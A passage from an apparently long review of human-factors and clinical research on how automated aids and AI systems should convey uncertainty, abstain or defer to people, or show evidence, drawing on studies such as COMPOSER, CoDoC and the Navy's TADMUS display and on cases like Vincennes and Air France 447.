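Early experiments found modest benefits. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) describes a 1988 experiment by Robert Sorkin and colleagues in which people steered a cursor while responding to alarms. The likelihood alarm helped people respond to the alarms when the steering was hard, but it did not improve their steering. In 2002, Mark St. John and Daniel Manes found that graded information made people more accurate in a visual search, though the search was their only task.

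Wickens and Colcombe then ran two experiments of their own, each with 12 student pilots, and found no overall benefit. To simulate flying, the pilots used a joystick to hold a cursor on target while a small display showed nearby traffic. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and the pilots had to pick out those that would come within three miles. In one condition, the edge of the display turned red when the system predicted a conflict. In another, it could also turn amber for a close call. Other trials used spoken alerts instead of colors.

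Adding a third alert level did not make pilots more accurate overall. In the first experiment, it made their control of the cursor about 7% worse, and it slowed their response to conflicts when the cursor was hard to control. In the second, it made pilots less accurate at spotting conflicts when the cursor was hard to control, which is when a likelihood alarm should help most.

The alert's accuracy at each level suggests a reason. In the first experiment, a full warning was correct 78% of the time with two levels and 81% with three. When there was no alert, there was still a conflict 29% of the time with two levels and 28% with three. When the middle level was shown, there was a real conflict in 10 of 21 cases. Pilots therefore had an additional signal to interpret, but the other two were barely more reliable than before. In the second experiment, missed conflicts fell from 18% to 14% of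 cases without an alert, but full warnings did not become more accurate.

This is partly a limit of the experiment, because a better system might have sorted the cases more cleanly. But any extra level should take the doubtful cases out of "danger" and "safe", so that the operator can act on those two faster and with less checking. If all three levels remain doubtful, the operator still has to check everything.

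Later studies have had mixed results. The 2024 paper cites experiments by Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey in which people responded better to an alarm with a "potentially too high" level than to one without it. It also cites work by Megan Bartlett and Jason McCarley in which participants used an aid to judge whether a pattern had more blue or orange dots. The aid gave its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39:1 or as a percentage, and none of these improved how well people used its advice.

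The paper suggests that graded alarms help mainly when people have a second task and little time to check. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the results for Wickens and Colcombe's pilots, who had a second task throughout, or for St. John and Manes's participants, who benefited without one.

### Numbers, bars and shaded bands

Designers also have to choose how to display confidence. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, used a horizontal bar with a number on it. The bar filled to match the percentage and was red at 75%, orange at 50% and yellow at 25%. The 41 students in their experiment looked at a simulated radar image for one second, saw an automated aid's confidence that the image contained a target, and then gave their own answer.

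The students understood the bar. With good images, they reported a target on 77% of trials when the aid showed 75%, 52% when it showed 50%, and 34% when it showed 25%. They also made more false alarms as the aid's confidence rose, which Spain and Bliss count as a drawback. Some of that increase is reasonable. If the image is too poor to help and a target is 75% likely, answering "target" every time will be right more often than guessing, even though every empty image becomes a false alarm.

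However, students interpreted the same number differently depending on the aid's reputation. Some believed their aid was advanced and others believed theirs was obsolete, although both gave the same advice. When images were poor and the aid showed 75%, students with the "advanced" aid reported a target on 85% of trials, compared with 74% for the others. An operator who has heard that a system is state of the art may therefore discount the uncertainty it reports.

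Where the figure appears may matter as much as its shape. In *Beyond Identity* (2011), Heather Neyedli, Justin Hollands and Greg Jamieson studied both in an aid that helps soldiers tell friend from enemy. They showed the aid's reliability as a pie chart or a random mesh, either combined with the aid's answer or separate from it. A separate gauge requires an extra glance and may go unread, as the altitude on the air adviser's console did on *Vincennes*.

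Taylor's team met a similar problem in a virtual-reality cockpit, where software flew the aircraft in a dogfight and the pilot could take over. Their display put the software's estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds in the pilot's line of sight, as a short code such as "W30: 75". There was little room for anything else. The software also revised its assessments several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display enough for people to follow. Pilots liked a simpler marker that showed whether the aircraft was offensive, neutral or defensive.

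A common objection to all such displays is that people misread them. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) provide recent evidence in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*. They asked 12 ward managers and four nurses at a German hospital to use forecasts of how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. One version showed only the forecast line. Another added a shaded band for the range of likely values and a button explaining that a wider band meant more uncertainty.

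Participants read the bands badly. The researchers scored their answers from 0 to 1, deducting points for both missed days and wrongly named days. When asked which days had the least uncertain forecast of care demand, participants scored only 0.38 on average. The bands also lowered their average confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Yet they identified the days that needed a staffing change about as well with the bands (0.94) as without them (0.96).

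The software marked the days that needed action in a separate overview, so participants could tell which days needed action without using the uncertainty bands. The study therefore does not show whether misreading uncertainty would harm decisions that depend on it. It does show that a format familiar to statisticians can confuse experienced professionals, even when an explanation is one click away and there is no emergency.

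The objection is weaker against formats that are easier to interpret. Spain and Bliss's students had no trouble following a bar with a number on it. Labels such as "high" and "low" are simpler still, but each needs a fixed meaning. In the 2024 experiment, students learned the percentage behind each label. Readers have no such percentages when a language model chooses its own hedges.

### Showing a warning only when it is needed

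Another reply to the objection is to change the screen only when the operator seems to trust the system too much. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested this with 116 people in an online drone simulator. At each checkpoint on a road, participants chose whether to let the drone look for potholes or inspect the picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather. Participants could expect to be right more than 75% of the time on their own.

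A gauge in the corner of the screen always showed the drone's current reliability. Participants who had only the gauge kept relying on the drone after the weather turned bad. For the others, the software stepped in when, at least twice in three checkpoints, they had chosen the drone though they would have done better themselves. Depending on the group, they got a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." These prompts changed what people did, and in one group they significantly improved people's choices between the drone and themselves.

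This is good evidence that people can overlook a gauge that is always there and still respond to a sudden prompt. Similarly, some of Taylor's pilots asked to see the situation marker only when they were on the defensive. But the method requires the software to have accurate estimates of how reliable both the system and the person are at that moment, which are hard to get in an emergency. In the simulator, the experimenters had set the drone's reliability and designed the pictures so that people would do well. In real use, the system would have to estimate its own reliability as accurately as it would to display a confidence figure.

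The software also must detect a pattern of misplaced trust before it can respond, and a missile crew may have only one decision to make. Designers could remove that requirement and show a warning whenever confidence falls below the decision threshold. The operator would then have less to read, but a blank screen would be ambiguous again, as it was for the Copenhagen dispatchers.

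## The case for declining to answer and handing over

A low-confidence warning leaves the verdict on the screen, where a hurried operator may follow it anyway. People who favor abstention want the system to withhold any verdict below some level of reliability and hand the case to a person. The icing experiments partly support this view, since pilots given wrong advice did worse than pilots with no aid.

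Declining to answer works only if the system can identify its own doubtful cases and the person who takes over will do better on them. Language models tend to guess, so they may be bad at identifying those cases.

### What abstention gains and costs

In the simplest method, the system computes a confidence score for each answer and withholds any answer that scores below a set threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and usually lowers the error rate among the answers it gives.

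Suppose an aid answers 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Its designers then make it abstain on the 200 cases where it is least certain, which contain 60 of the errors. It now answers 80% of cases, and its error rate on those falls from 10% to 5%. But a person still has to decide the other 200. If that person gets 15% of them wrong, total errors fall from 100 to 70 (40 from the aid and 30 from the person), but if the person gets 40% wrong, the total rises to 120. Handing over reduces total errors only if the person errs on fewer than 30% of the 200 cases, because the aid would have been wrong on 60 of them.

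That calculation leaves out delay. If the handover takes long enough to ruin 20 of the 200 cases whatever the person decides, the person can make at most 40 errors in the other 180, or about 22%. These cases also tend to be harder than typical ones, because an aid is often uncertain when the sound is bad or a test result is missing, and the person has to work with the same information.

A handover that reduces errors on average may still include too many cases. Suppose 40 of the 60 errors are in the 100 least certain cases, and the person gets 25% wrong, whichever cases they receive.

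| Cases handed over | Aid's errors | Person's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 least certain | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| 200 least certain | 40 | 50 | 90 |

Handing over 100 cases is better than handing over 200, and both are better than handing over none. The aid should hand a case to the person only if, after allowing for delay, it is more likely than the person to be wrong about it.

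Designers can build this rule into a system by assigning a penalty to abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.3 for an abstention, the system minimizes its expected penalty by abstaining whenever its chance of being wrong is above 30%. The abstention penalty represents the person's error rate plus the harm from waiting. Using the same penalty for every case therefore assumes that the person is equally good at all of them.

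A system that declines to answer can leave people with a large share of the cases. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* describes a system that looked for additional illnesses in patients' records. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms in one number, was 0.70 when it answered every case. To reach 0.82, two versions of the system had to pass 49% and 54% of patients to a person. A clinic with time to spare might accept that, but emergency department staff would still have to handle about half the cases themselves and also read the system's refusals.

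### Prediction sets with a guaranteed hit rate

A system can also narrow the possibilities without choosing among them. Conformal prediction, for example, turns confidence scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time.

Suppose the designers have 99 past cases with known answers. They rank the 99 probabilities that the system gave to the right answers, from highest to lowest, and take the 90th, which might be 15%. For a new case, the system lists every answer to which it gives at least 15%. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its right answer is equally likely to land in any of 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90 and being on the list.

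An air defense aid might give a contact a 70% chance of being a friendly jet, 20% of being a cruise missile and 10% of being a drone. With the 15% cutoff, it would display "friendly jet or cruise missile". Listing two possibilities instead of one answer is a partial refusal, and it does not tell the crew whether the contact is a threat, which is what they need to know.

The guarantee has two weaknesses in an emergency. It holds on average over all cases, so a 90% hit rate could mean 95% on 900 easy cases and 45% on 100 hard ones. It also depends on new cases resembling the old ones, so it can fail under distribution shift, which is when an operator most needs a warning. Still, *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a review of 50 works, cites evidence that such sets improve people's decisions, as well as a use of the method to decide when a robot should ask a person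 for help.

### A sepsis model that can return "indeterminate"

Conformal methods can also detect a case unlike anything in the system's past data. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors suspect it. The model compares each patient's data with stored examples of patients who had sepsis and patients who did not. If the data do not match the examples closely enough, it returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk score. Missing results, typing errors and unfamiliar kinds of patient can all cause this.

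The team tested COMPOSER on the records of 515,720 patients in the intensive care units and emergency departments of two hospital systems. It gave a score for 75% to 86% of the time windows. At the hospital that had supplied no training data, it produced 86% fewer false alarms than a plain neural network in intensive care and 78% fewer in the emergency department. Abstention may not explain the whole difference, because COMPOSER also handled missing data differently. Abstaining seemed to cause few missed patients. In a typical group, the model returned "indeterminate" throughout the critical period for only about 1% of patients with sepsis.

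Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues then studied what happened when two emergency departments in San Diego began using it (*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, 2024). They compared 5,065 sepsis patients from before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. After the launch, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in the hospital. A statistical model fitted to the earlier period had predicted 11.4%, or about 22 more deaths.

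This evidence is encouraging but weaker than a randomized trial. The death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. The improvement was also significant at only one of the two hospitals, and the study had no comparison department without the software over the same months.

The study also shows little about handovers, because nobody had to act on a refusal. Nurses got an alert when a patient's score passed a threshold, and Boussina and colleagues describe no separate message for indeterminate patients. The nurses therefore seem to have seen no alert for an indeterminate patient, just as for a low-risk one. Abstention was still useful as a filter that removed bad alarms. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month, and they closed only about 6% without a response.

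COMPOSER's successor looks for more evidence before involving a nurse. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that treats risk scores between 0.5 and 0.75 as uncertain. For patients in that range, a language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of illnesses that resemble it, and separate calculators rank the possible diagnoses. The system sends an alert only if severe sepsis is in the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. In 754 emergency visits in 2024, this raised the share of correct alerts from 25% to 58%, while the system still caught 71% of sepsis cases. When the missing evidence is already in the records, software may be able to fetch it faster than a person could take over the case.

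### Learning when a person would do better

COMPOSER abstains when the patient's data look unfamiliar, regardless of whether the doctor will find the case easier. Learned deferral compares how well the system and the doctor are likely to handle the case. Designers can train a system to predict and defer at the same time or, as *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) notes, add deferral to a finished predictor.

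*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; final version published in 2023) took the second route with CoDoC. CoDoC works with a finished diagnostic system and needs only its confidence score. The team collected past cases, each with the system's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. From these, CoDoC estimates how often the system and the clinicians were right at each score. It passes a new case to a clinician if clinicians did better at that score. Hospitals can choose how heavily to weigh missed disease against false alarms.

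The main test used records from 25,856 women in a British breast screening program. Normally two specialists read each X-ray, and a third may settle disagreements. Using CoDoC to choose between the AI system and this procedure cut false positives by 25% without missing more cancers. It also cut human readings by 66%, from 2.1 per case to 0.7.

Results were more mixed for tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, where CoDoC improved three of five commercial systems but not the two best. To estimate the most that any confidence-based rule could achieve, the team allowed CoDoC up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferral and trained it on the test cases themselves, which gave it an unfair advantage. It still barely improved the two best systems. At almost every confidence level, the radiologists did not improve on these systems by enough to justify a handover, so a low score alone is a poor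 reason to call a doctor.

For handing over to help, people and machines need to be good at different cases. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a 2025 study of liver scarring, radiologists were better at recognizing advanced scarring and the model was better at recognizing early scarring. A system that chose between them reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

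Dvijotham and colleagues calculated CoDoC's gains from past records, assuming that doctors would judge deferred cases as well as doctors had judged such cases before the system existed. Researchers have begun to question part of that assumption in papers such as *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026). The assumption is even weaker in emergencies, because a specialist's record in a quiet reading room is poor evidence of how well an interrupted doctor will judge a case in thirty seconds.

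### Operators read something into a refusal

The handover may also change the person's judgment. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians in nine American states. Each clinician decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. They judged three cases alone, then six with an aid that scored each possible cause.

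The researchers randomly divided the clinicians into two groups. One group saw every score, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of all the wrong scores and a few right ones. The figures below cover only the decisions on which the aid was wrong or would have abstained.

| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Unneeded treatments | Missed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
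| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| All scores | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| The deferral message | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong scores did damage, as supporters of abstention would expect. Withholding them returned unneeded treatments to their normal rate but did not reduce missed treatments. Many clinicians seem to have taken "the model defers to you" as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had all ticked a box beforehand confirming that the aid "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the missed treatments, which is that the scores still on the screen drew attention to the other causes.

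Even without AI, clinicians got 38% of these decisions wrong, which would fail the 30% test in the worked example. Abstention could still help here because about 89% of the withheld scores were wrong. The researchers achieved that rate by using the known diagnoses, which no system has in an emergency. Familiarity with such tools may also help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one at work and by 2 points among those who had. However, this comparison was exploratory, and the two groups differed in other ways.

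A refusal is often evidence, so telling operators to ignore refusals would be too simple. COMPOSER returned "indeterminate" for about 20% of time windows without sepsis and 8% of those with it. On average, an indeterminate result cuts the odds of sepsis to two-fifths of what they were, so a nurse would be right to find it mildly reassuring.

Other systems have the opposite pattern. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where few patients had a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed-lung cases. A deferral from such a system should make a doctor more worried. Two hospitals could use systems with opposite patterns but display the same message, and a doctor who moved from one to the other could not tell which inference to draw.

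Pesenti and colleagues also found that people can become less accurate when most of the cases deferred to them have the same answer. They asked 226 people to sort 150 deferred images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. People recognized 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. Accuracy on the galaxies that were not smooth also fell when those were the large majority. People may expect a mixture of answers and start to doubt themselves after a long run of the same one.

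In combat, operators tend to read a refusal as a threat. Some soldiers' rifles can carry an identification system that queries a transponder on another soldier's helmet and shows "unknown" if no reply comes. In a 2009 experiment with a simulated aid of this kind, Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands told some participants how reliable the "unknown" signal was. Those participants relied on the signal more appropriately than others who had to work out its reliability for themselves. This suggests that telling operators how reliable the signal is could partly remedy the problem, although its reliability changes with the number of friends and enemies nearby.

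People may lean toward treating the unidentified as enemies even when no machine prompts them to. Scimex's *Unidentified bystanders in warzones are seen as guilty until proven innocent* (2024) reports five experiments in which 2,204 people in the United States and Britain decided whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous target if the bomb would also kill a bystander. About 24% of Americans approved when the bystander was a civilian, and 53% when the bystander was unidentified. The choices were hypothetical, and trained crews may judge differently. But the crew of *Gettysburg*, with much more at stake, also took "unknown" tracks for missiles.

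### The stall warning on Air France 447

A system can also abstain without telling anyone. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the plane's airspeed probes and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls then raised the nose until the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

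A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the plane was still stalled. The warning depended on sensors that measure the angle at which air meets the wings. The software treated their readings as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, on the assumption that no airliner flies that slowly, and without valid readings it gave no warning.

This made the warning work backward. Lowering the nose gets an aircraft out of a stall, but when the pilot did so, the measured speed rose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. When he raised the nose, it stopped. The BEA found that at least twice the pilots responded to the returning warning by pulling up. They never discussed the warning, so nobody can be sure how they understood the silence. They had also failed to respond correctly during the 54 seconds when it was sounding. Even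 so, a crew that took silence to mean "not stalled" would have learned to raise the nose when they needed to lower it.

### What a usable refusal contains

These cases suggest that an operator needs four things from a refusal: the reason for it, what still works, a safe default action and enough notice to take over.

When a system declines to answer, knowing why helps the operator decide what to fix and avoid drawing the wrong conclusion. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how staff should treat a patient with an indeterminate result differently from a low-risk one. They propose separating indeterminate results by cause, so that a doctor who sees that data are missing could order more tests. On Flight 447, the computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but no display stated this clearly, and the BEA listed the omission among the factors in the accident.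 The pilots never called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. A "Stall warning unavailable" message would at least have made clear that the warning's silence did not mean the aircraft was safe. But some systems cannot identify a reason. A low confidence score can come from bad data, an unusual patient or a close call between two diagnoses, and the score alone does not distinguish them.

Knowing what still works lets the operator carry on with the rest of the equipment. The pilots of Flight 447 still had good readings of the nose's angle and the engines' thrust, which the procedure for unreliable airspeed uses. However, in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the aid kept showing its other scores when it withheld some, and clinicians may have given those it showed too much weight. They still missed more treatments even though the survey made them rate the likelihood of every condition, including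 the withheld ones. Telling people that a question remains open may not be enough to make them treat it as open.

A safe default is an action that works tolerably well whatever the missing answer is. For COMPOSER, it is the hospital's usual sepsis screening, which continues with or without a score. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a default that needs no operator. The software forecasts how a leak will spread while a ship takes on hydrogen fuel. A separate shutdown system closes the valves once the gas reaches a flammable concentration, whatever the forecast and even if the AI fails. The researchers tested the forecasts on recorded gas releases but have not yet tried the aid with operators.

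Air defense has no equivalent. Holding fire would probably have saved the Tornado, but against a real anti-radiation missile it could have killed the battery's crew. A system that declines to answer can remind the crew of a default for such cases, but somebody has to weigh those two risks beforehand to set that default.

The notice a person needs depends on how long they take to understand the situation. COMPOSER updates its scores hourly, so a nurse has time to order a blood test. The autopilot on Flight 447 disconnected without warning, and the plane hit the water less than four and a half minutes later. A Patriot crew may have a minute or less in total, so a refusal based on the current contact's score can arrive only when the crew already needs an answer.

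Refusals that depend on a known condition can come much earlier. The IFF on *Gettysburg* had been failing for weeks, and a Copenhagen dispatcher can hear within seconds that a caller is speaking English. The system could announce at the start of a watch or call that it will not classify these cases. The crew would then have time to arrange another source of identification, and the dispatcher would have time to question the caller without waiting for an alert.

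## The case for showing evidence instead of a verdict

A system that declines to answer usually still has data that would help the person who takes over. Some designers want the system to always show this data, along with what is missing and what it assumes, and leave the judgment to the operator.

The main argument for showing evidence is that operators often know things the system doesn't. Suppose software puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 60%, largely because of a fast pulse, and the doctor knows the patient just ran up the stairs. If the screen shows only "60%", the doctor can't tell how much of the figure to discount. If it lists the pulse as the main reason, the doctor can disregard it.

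A list of reasons also keeps the operator from counting the same fact twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a contact is initially ten times as likely to be a friendly jet as a missile. Its flight path doubles the odds of a missile and its silence on IFF multiplies them by five, so the system reports a 50% chance of a missile. An operator who then notices the silence and multiplies the odds by five again will arrive at 83%. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have made this mistake with the missile symbol.

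Tim Miller gave the idea its current name, "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). In Miller's scheme, the system may filter out unlikely possibilities, but the person chooses which of the rest to examine and asks for the evidence for and against each.

### The Navy's display after the Vincennes

The U.S. Navy built something similar in the 1990s. In response to the *Vincennes* shootdown, it started a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the resulting display, which was meant for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer who works alongside the captain.

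Researchers first tested experienced officers on existing equipment in simulated missions. The officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and sometimes remembered a climbing aircraft as descending. They also tended to stick with their first assessment of a contact, regardless of what they learned later. The crew of *Vincennes* had made much the same mistakes.

The designers decided that the software should do little processing and present data the ship already had in a more usable form. On existing displays, officers had to work out whether an aircraft was climbing. The new display put an arrow in each aircraft's readout to show whether it was climbing, level or descending. When an officer selected an aircraft, another panel plotted its altitude against its distance from the ship and replayed its past movements. The same plot showed whether the aircraft was close enough to attack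 the ship and whether the ship could hit the aircraft.

A panel called "Basis for Assessment" listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a contact, what was unknown, and what an officer had to assume to accept the assessment. For instance, calling an aircraft a threat might require assuming that it carried a weapon. An officer who saw that assumption could send a friendly aircraft to take a look. The software still produced a threat assessment, but the panel made it much easier to question.

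On *Vincennes*, such a panel might have listed one military IFF reply as evidence for "F-14", and a civilian code and a steady climb as evidence against it. It would have shown the IFF range setting only if the designers had foreseen that problem.

Eight teams of experienced officers tried the display in a simulator. The four scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many contacts, some highly ambiguous, arriving in a short time. Each team ran two scenarios with the new display next to its usual equipment and two with the usual equipment alone. Observers who checked once a minute found the officers attending to the new display 66% of the time, and the officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

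Teams with the display picked out significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not toward the end, when those contacts may have been obvious anyway. They were significantly more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats. They spent less time passing sensor data to each other by voice, and fewer of their requests for clarification were about speed or altitude.

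These are good results for a small experiment, but the researchers didn't have the resources to measure the panels separately, so we don't know how much the altitude trend or the list of evidence contributed. They also tested an earlier version of the display than the one they describe. They don't report how often teams fired on friendly or neutral aircraft, the mistake that prompted the program. Officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding such mistakes, but that is only their opinion.

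The officers mostly used the panels that gave a quick look at a contact, and they found text-heavy panels harder to use. They thought the list of evidence helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it.

### Describing the situation or telling people what to do

A system can also hold back at a later stage, by describing the situation without recommending an action. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports a 2001 icing experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which wrong commands did more harm than wrong descriptions. Wrong information was especially harmful when the icing conditions were unfamiliar to the pilot. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays, which describe the situation, may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

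One plausible reason is that a description is easier to check than an instruction. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail can compare this with how the aircraft is handling, but one who reads only an instruction has to guess the diagnosis behind it.

But "ice on the tail" is also a conclusion software draws from sensor data, as "F-14" was on *Vincennes*. Describing the problem instead of issuing a command reduces the damage when the system is wrong, but the operator may still need to see the evidence behind the description.

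Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that when a computer recommends an action that can kill someone, the person who carries it out may feel that the computer made the decision. Cummings calls this a "moral buffer". One example is APACHE, a hospital tool that helps judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant for doctors only to consult it, but Cummings worries that overworked staff could come to treat its output as the decision to end life support.

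Cummings has some indirect evidence that a sense of responsibility affects accuracy. In a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people who had to justify their performance in a flight simulation made fewer errors of omission and commission. The experiment varied what people had to justify but kept the display the same, so it supports holding operators accountable. It supports evidence displays only if they make people feel that the decision is theirs. Fairness is also a concern, because an operator given ten seconds and a page of data may be blamed for a decision that nobody could have made well.

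### How American medical rules treat urgent decisions

American law on medical software relies on the same idea. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The first two limit the data it can use, so software that analyzes medical images, for example, doesn't qualify. The third is that it supports or recommends decisions rather than directing them. The fourth is that professionals can "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

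*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The current version is dated January 29, 2026. For software to meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and show what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing or corrupted data. It also recommends putting the most relevant information first to avoid overloading the reader. The Navy's evidence panel did several of these things.

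However, the FDA doesn't accept this safeguard for urgent decisions. Under its guidance, software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails the fourth criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, even if it shows its reasons clearly. Software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is also a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a similar program that estimates a patient's risk of future events from ordinary records.

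The previous guidance, from 2022, had the same result through its reading of the third criterion, which required that software "is not intended to support time-critical decision-making" (quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*). The 2026 revision dropped this condition and deals with urgency under the fourth criterion. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's overall approach is the same, although some readers took the change as a relaxation. Covington also points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

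The change in reasoning matters, even if the outcome stayed the same. In 2022, urgent software failed the third criterion because of its purpose. The FDA now objects that evidence can't protect people who have no time to read it. Software that fails the test is subject to device regulation, not banned. That regulation can include FDA review before the software goes on sale, so that someone other than the hurried clinician has checked it.

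### What people do with the evidence

Another problem, besides time, is that evidence shown next to a wrong answer often fails to expose it. In 2023, before their work on deferral messages, Jabbour and colleagues published a randomized experiment in which 457 American clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Some saw only the AI's predictions, and others also saw image-based explanations.

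| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost with the biased model, and that gain could be due to chance. They didn't make clinicians trust the wrong answers more, but *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which explanations led people, including experts in the field, to trust a system blindly.

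Supporters of showing evidence can fairly object that explaining a model is different from giving evidence about the patient. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, distinguishes getting people to weigh the evidence themselves from helping them understand the system. Marking the part of an X-ray that influenced a model doesn't tell a doctor what is wrong there. The clinicians also saw the model's verdict throughout, which the purest form of evaluative AI would remove.

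Two experiments removed the verdict, with different results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked people to sort house prices into low, medium and high. People who saw evidence for and against each category made more accurate decisions than people who got a recommendation. They relied less on the system when it was wrong, but also ignored it slightly more often when it was right.

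*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, given 20 facts about them. The error score below is the average squared gap between estimate and outcome, so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| What participants saw | Seconds per decision | Error score |
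|---|---|---|
| No AI | 41 | 0.200 |
| Recommendation only | 41 | 0.173 |
| Evidence only | 56 | 0.185 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 57 | 0.201 |
| Evidence on request | 52 | 0.230 |

Showing evidence did slow people down, but the differences in error could be due to chance. A fifteen-second delay hardly matters when estimating someone's income, but it would use up a quarter of the minute a Patriot crew has. Only 63% of the people who could request evidence opened both sides every time, even though they were paid more for better estimates.

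Neither experiment was a good test of the main argument for showing evidence. The participants were laypeople who knew almost nothing about the house or the stranger beyond what the model was given, so they had little to add. A doctor who has examined the patient can add information the model wasn't given.

### Cues that people can read at a glance

The usual reply to the objection about time is that a display doesn't have to show all the evidence. An arrow for rising altitude takes no longer to read than the word "hostile", and it spares the operator from comparing numbers. According to Cummings, controllers on the *Vincennes* had to make that comparison in their heads or on scratch pads during combat. The officers who tested the TADMUS display preferred the panels they could read quickly.

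Brief cues can still fail under pressure. *Testing the effectiveness of icons for supporting distributed team decision making* describes a simulated military task in which an icon showed people that they had received information. The icon improved their decisions only when they had plenty of time. As the pressure rose, people with the icon increasingly decided before reading the most important information. People still have to read the information after seeing such an icon, so the cue should contain the fact itself, as the altitude arrow does.

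Another way to save time is to show the evidence before the emergency. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 32 professional pilots who had to choose an airport to divert to. One version of their software recommended up to three airports once something had gone wrong. Another made no recommendations but highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight. Pilots with these continuous hints thought more about matters the software didn't cover. They decided faster when the software gave these hints and also recommended airports in the emergency, because by then they knew the situation and could judge a recommendation against it.

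This works for airports because they don't move. A missile crew can't study a contact before it appears, but it can learn beforehand which airliners are due and whether its IFF is working.

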